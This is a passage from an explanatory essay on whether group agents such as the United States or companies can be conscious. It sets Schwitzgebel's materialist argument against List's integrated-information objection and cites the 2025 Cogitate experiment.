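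Naotsugu Tsuchiya and colleagues replied in 2020 that a science of consciousness can start from the structure of experience as well as from behaviour. A defender can add that every human brain contains loops, so researchers can test the theory on people by comparing waking with sleep or the cortex with the cerebellum. They can then extend it to stranger systems, as astronomers extend physics to places they cannot visit. Others have objected that the argument would also count against any theory on which consciousness depends on an internal feature that can vary while behaviour stays the same.

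Objecting to the size of the unfolded network does not answer the argument, which only requires that such a network be possible. The reply about human brains seems better, but it makes the theory's conclusions about groups seem weakly supported, because companies are very different from the cases in which anyone can check the theory.

The Cogitate Consortium tested some of integrated information theory's predictions about human brains in a large experiment, published in 2025. It asked supporters of the theory and of a rival, global neuronal workspace theory, to agree in advance on predictions that could count against their own theory. The rival theory holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, with the prefrontal cortex playing a central part. The team showed 256 people faces, objects, letters and letter-like symbols for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds each, and recorded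 their brain activity with scanners, magnetic sensors or electrodes inside the skull.

Areas at the back of the brain stayed active for as long as the picture was visible, as integrated information theory predicted. The theory also required those areas to stay synchronised with one another, and they did not. The workspace theory did no better, because the second burst of activity it predicted when the picture disappeared was mostly missing, and the prefrontal cortex carried information about only some features of what people saw. Nobody measured Φ itself, but the missing synchrony is still a difficulty for a theory that explains experience by the connections between those areas.

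### The case for a conscious United States

Schwitzgebel's argument starts from materialism, the view that people are conscious because of the way their matter is organised. It does not rely on any one theory of consciousness. One can set it out like this:

1. If materialism is true, whether something is conscious depends on how its matter is organised.
2. Rabbits are conscious, so the organisation need not be especially intelligent.
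3. Aliens who behaved much as we do would be conscious, even if their bodies worked very differently.
4. The bodies of such aliens could be scattered in space or consist of smaller animals, so neither feature rules out consciousness.
5. The United States has the relevant kind of organisation to at least the same degree as a rabbit.
6. So if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious.

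To support the premise about scattered bodies, he imagines squid-like creatures whose brains are spread across a thousand detachable limbs that communicate by light. For the premise about bodies made of smaller animals, he imagines visitors who look like woolly mammoths, enjoy Shakespeare and get married. Their heads contain ten million insects, none of which individually knows about Shakespeare. He thinks we would be prejudiced to deny that these creatures felt anything if they moved in next door.

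The premise about the United States rests partly on a rough calculation. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with around 10³ connections each, or 10¹⁴ connections. The country has about 3 × 10⁸ people, each with about 10⁸ light-sensitive cells in an eye. If one three-hundredth of what those cells detect comes from other people in the relevant way, the country also has about 10¹⁴ connections. Schwitzgebel accepts that a huge download would not be conscious, so he adds that the country uses its information to pursue goals, as when it monitors space for asteroids, counts its citizens, or threatens other countries and reconciles with them.

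The calculation is weaker evidence than the behaviour. If ten million people watch the same football match, their eyes receive a vast amount of information, but most of it is duplicated. As for the behaviour, Chalmers suggested to Schwitzgebel that the country's abilities might come mostly from the abilities of its people and only slightly from the relations between them. For example, an army goes around a mountain because its soldiers can see the mountain. Schwitzgebel answers that a rabbit also relies on its parts, since its visual system may detect a snake and then pass on the result. That is a fair reply to the general principle, but unlike a soldier, a rabbit's visual system has no experiences of its own, as far as we know.

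A materialist could avoid the conclusion that the United States is conscious by holding that consciousness requires neurons, or language. Requiring neurons seems arbitrary to Schwitzgebel, since the universe might contain many kinds of intelligent creature. Requiring language excludes dogs and babies, and doesn't obviously exclude the United States, which issues statements. Schwitzgebel is not certain of his conclusion, and says that his argument may instead challenge materialists to find a good criterion for consciousness that excludes the United States.

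### The case against feeling companies

List accepts that a university sleeps, in a sense, when it closes for the holidays, but this concerns only awareness. Inferring experience from awareness requires what he calls a bridge principle, which states what a system must be like to feel something. The simplest such principle is that every agent has experiences, which is close to the last step in the inference from feedback to a subject. List rejects it because it would imply that simple robots, and perhaps thermostats, are conscious. A principle that required thoughts about one's own thoughts would be too strict, because it would exclude many animals.

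He thinks the most promising principle comes from integrated information theory, but he assumes only the part that says a high level of consciousness requires a high Φ. He argues that Φ is low in group agents because departments in large organisations depend more on their own members than on one another, and most of the thinking happens inside individual heads. He adds that a board of directors would still work fairly well if someone replaced a few members with a random process.

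An invented committee shows how the point about boards affects the measure. Three members each vote yes or no, then all adopt the majority view. By the simplified formula, Φ is about 1.31 bits. Now suppose they follow an absurd rule instead, and all adopt "yes" if an odd number of them voted yes and "no" otherwise. Changing any one vote now reverses the result, and Φ rises to 2 bits. Even a thousand members could not score more than 2 bits under either rule, because they would all end up with the same view. Good committees resist noise, which lowers their score. Similar resilience helps a firm remain the same agent when staff leave, so a trait that makes a group a better agent may weaken its case for being a conscious subject.

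The exclusion postulate gives List a further argument against group consciousness, since a member's brain almost certainly has a higher Φ than her company. List does not rely on the postulate, and Schwitzgebel rejects it. *What it might be like to be a group agent* argues that List dismisses group consciousness too quickly, because a group could at least in principle be integrated enough to be conscious. List allows for such groups in science fiction and denies only that existing organisations are integrated enough.

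List and Schwitzgebel disagree about whether the United States has the kind of organisation that matters for consciousness. Both think that the country processes information, monitors itself and pursues goals. Schwitzgebel treats these abilities as the organisation that matters, while List thinks that the parts must also be so interdependent that the system cannot be divided into nearly independent pieces. A rabbit's brain meets that standard far better than the United States does.

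His answer also undermines the premise about aliens. If a high Φ is necessary for consciousness, a visitor who loved Shakespeare and complained of toothache would feel nothing if her brain happened to be feedforward. Anyone who finds that incredible has a reason to side with Schwitzgebel, unless they find a conscious country even harder to believe, in which case they have a reason to side with List. Neither reaction is much of an argument. A theory of consciousness that had passed its tests would make the choice easier, but the 2025 experiment did not produce one.

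Whether an agent is also a conscious subject may affect what rights it should have. List and Pettit hold that an oil company should answer for its spills but should have only rights that serve the interests of people and perhaps animals. If the company cannot suffer apart from its members, this unequal treatment is easy to justify. Schwitzgebel asks whether ExxonMobil or an aircraft carrier might have rights too, if either is conscious, and says he doesn't know.
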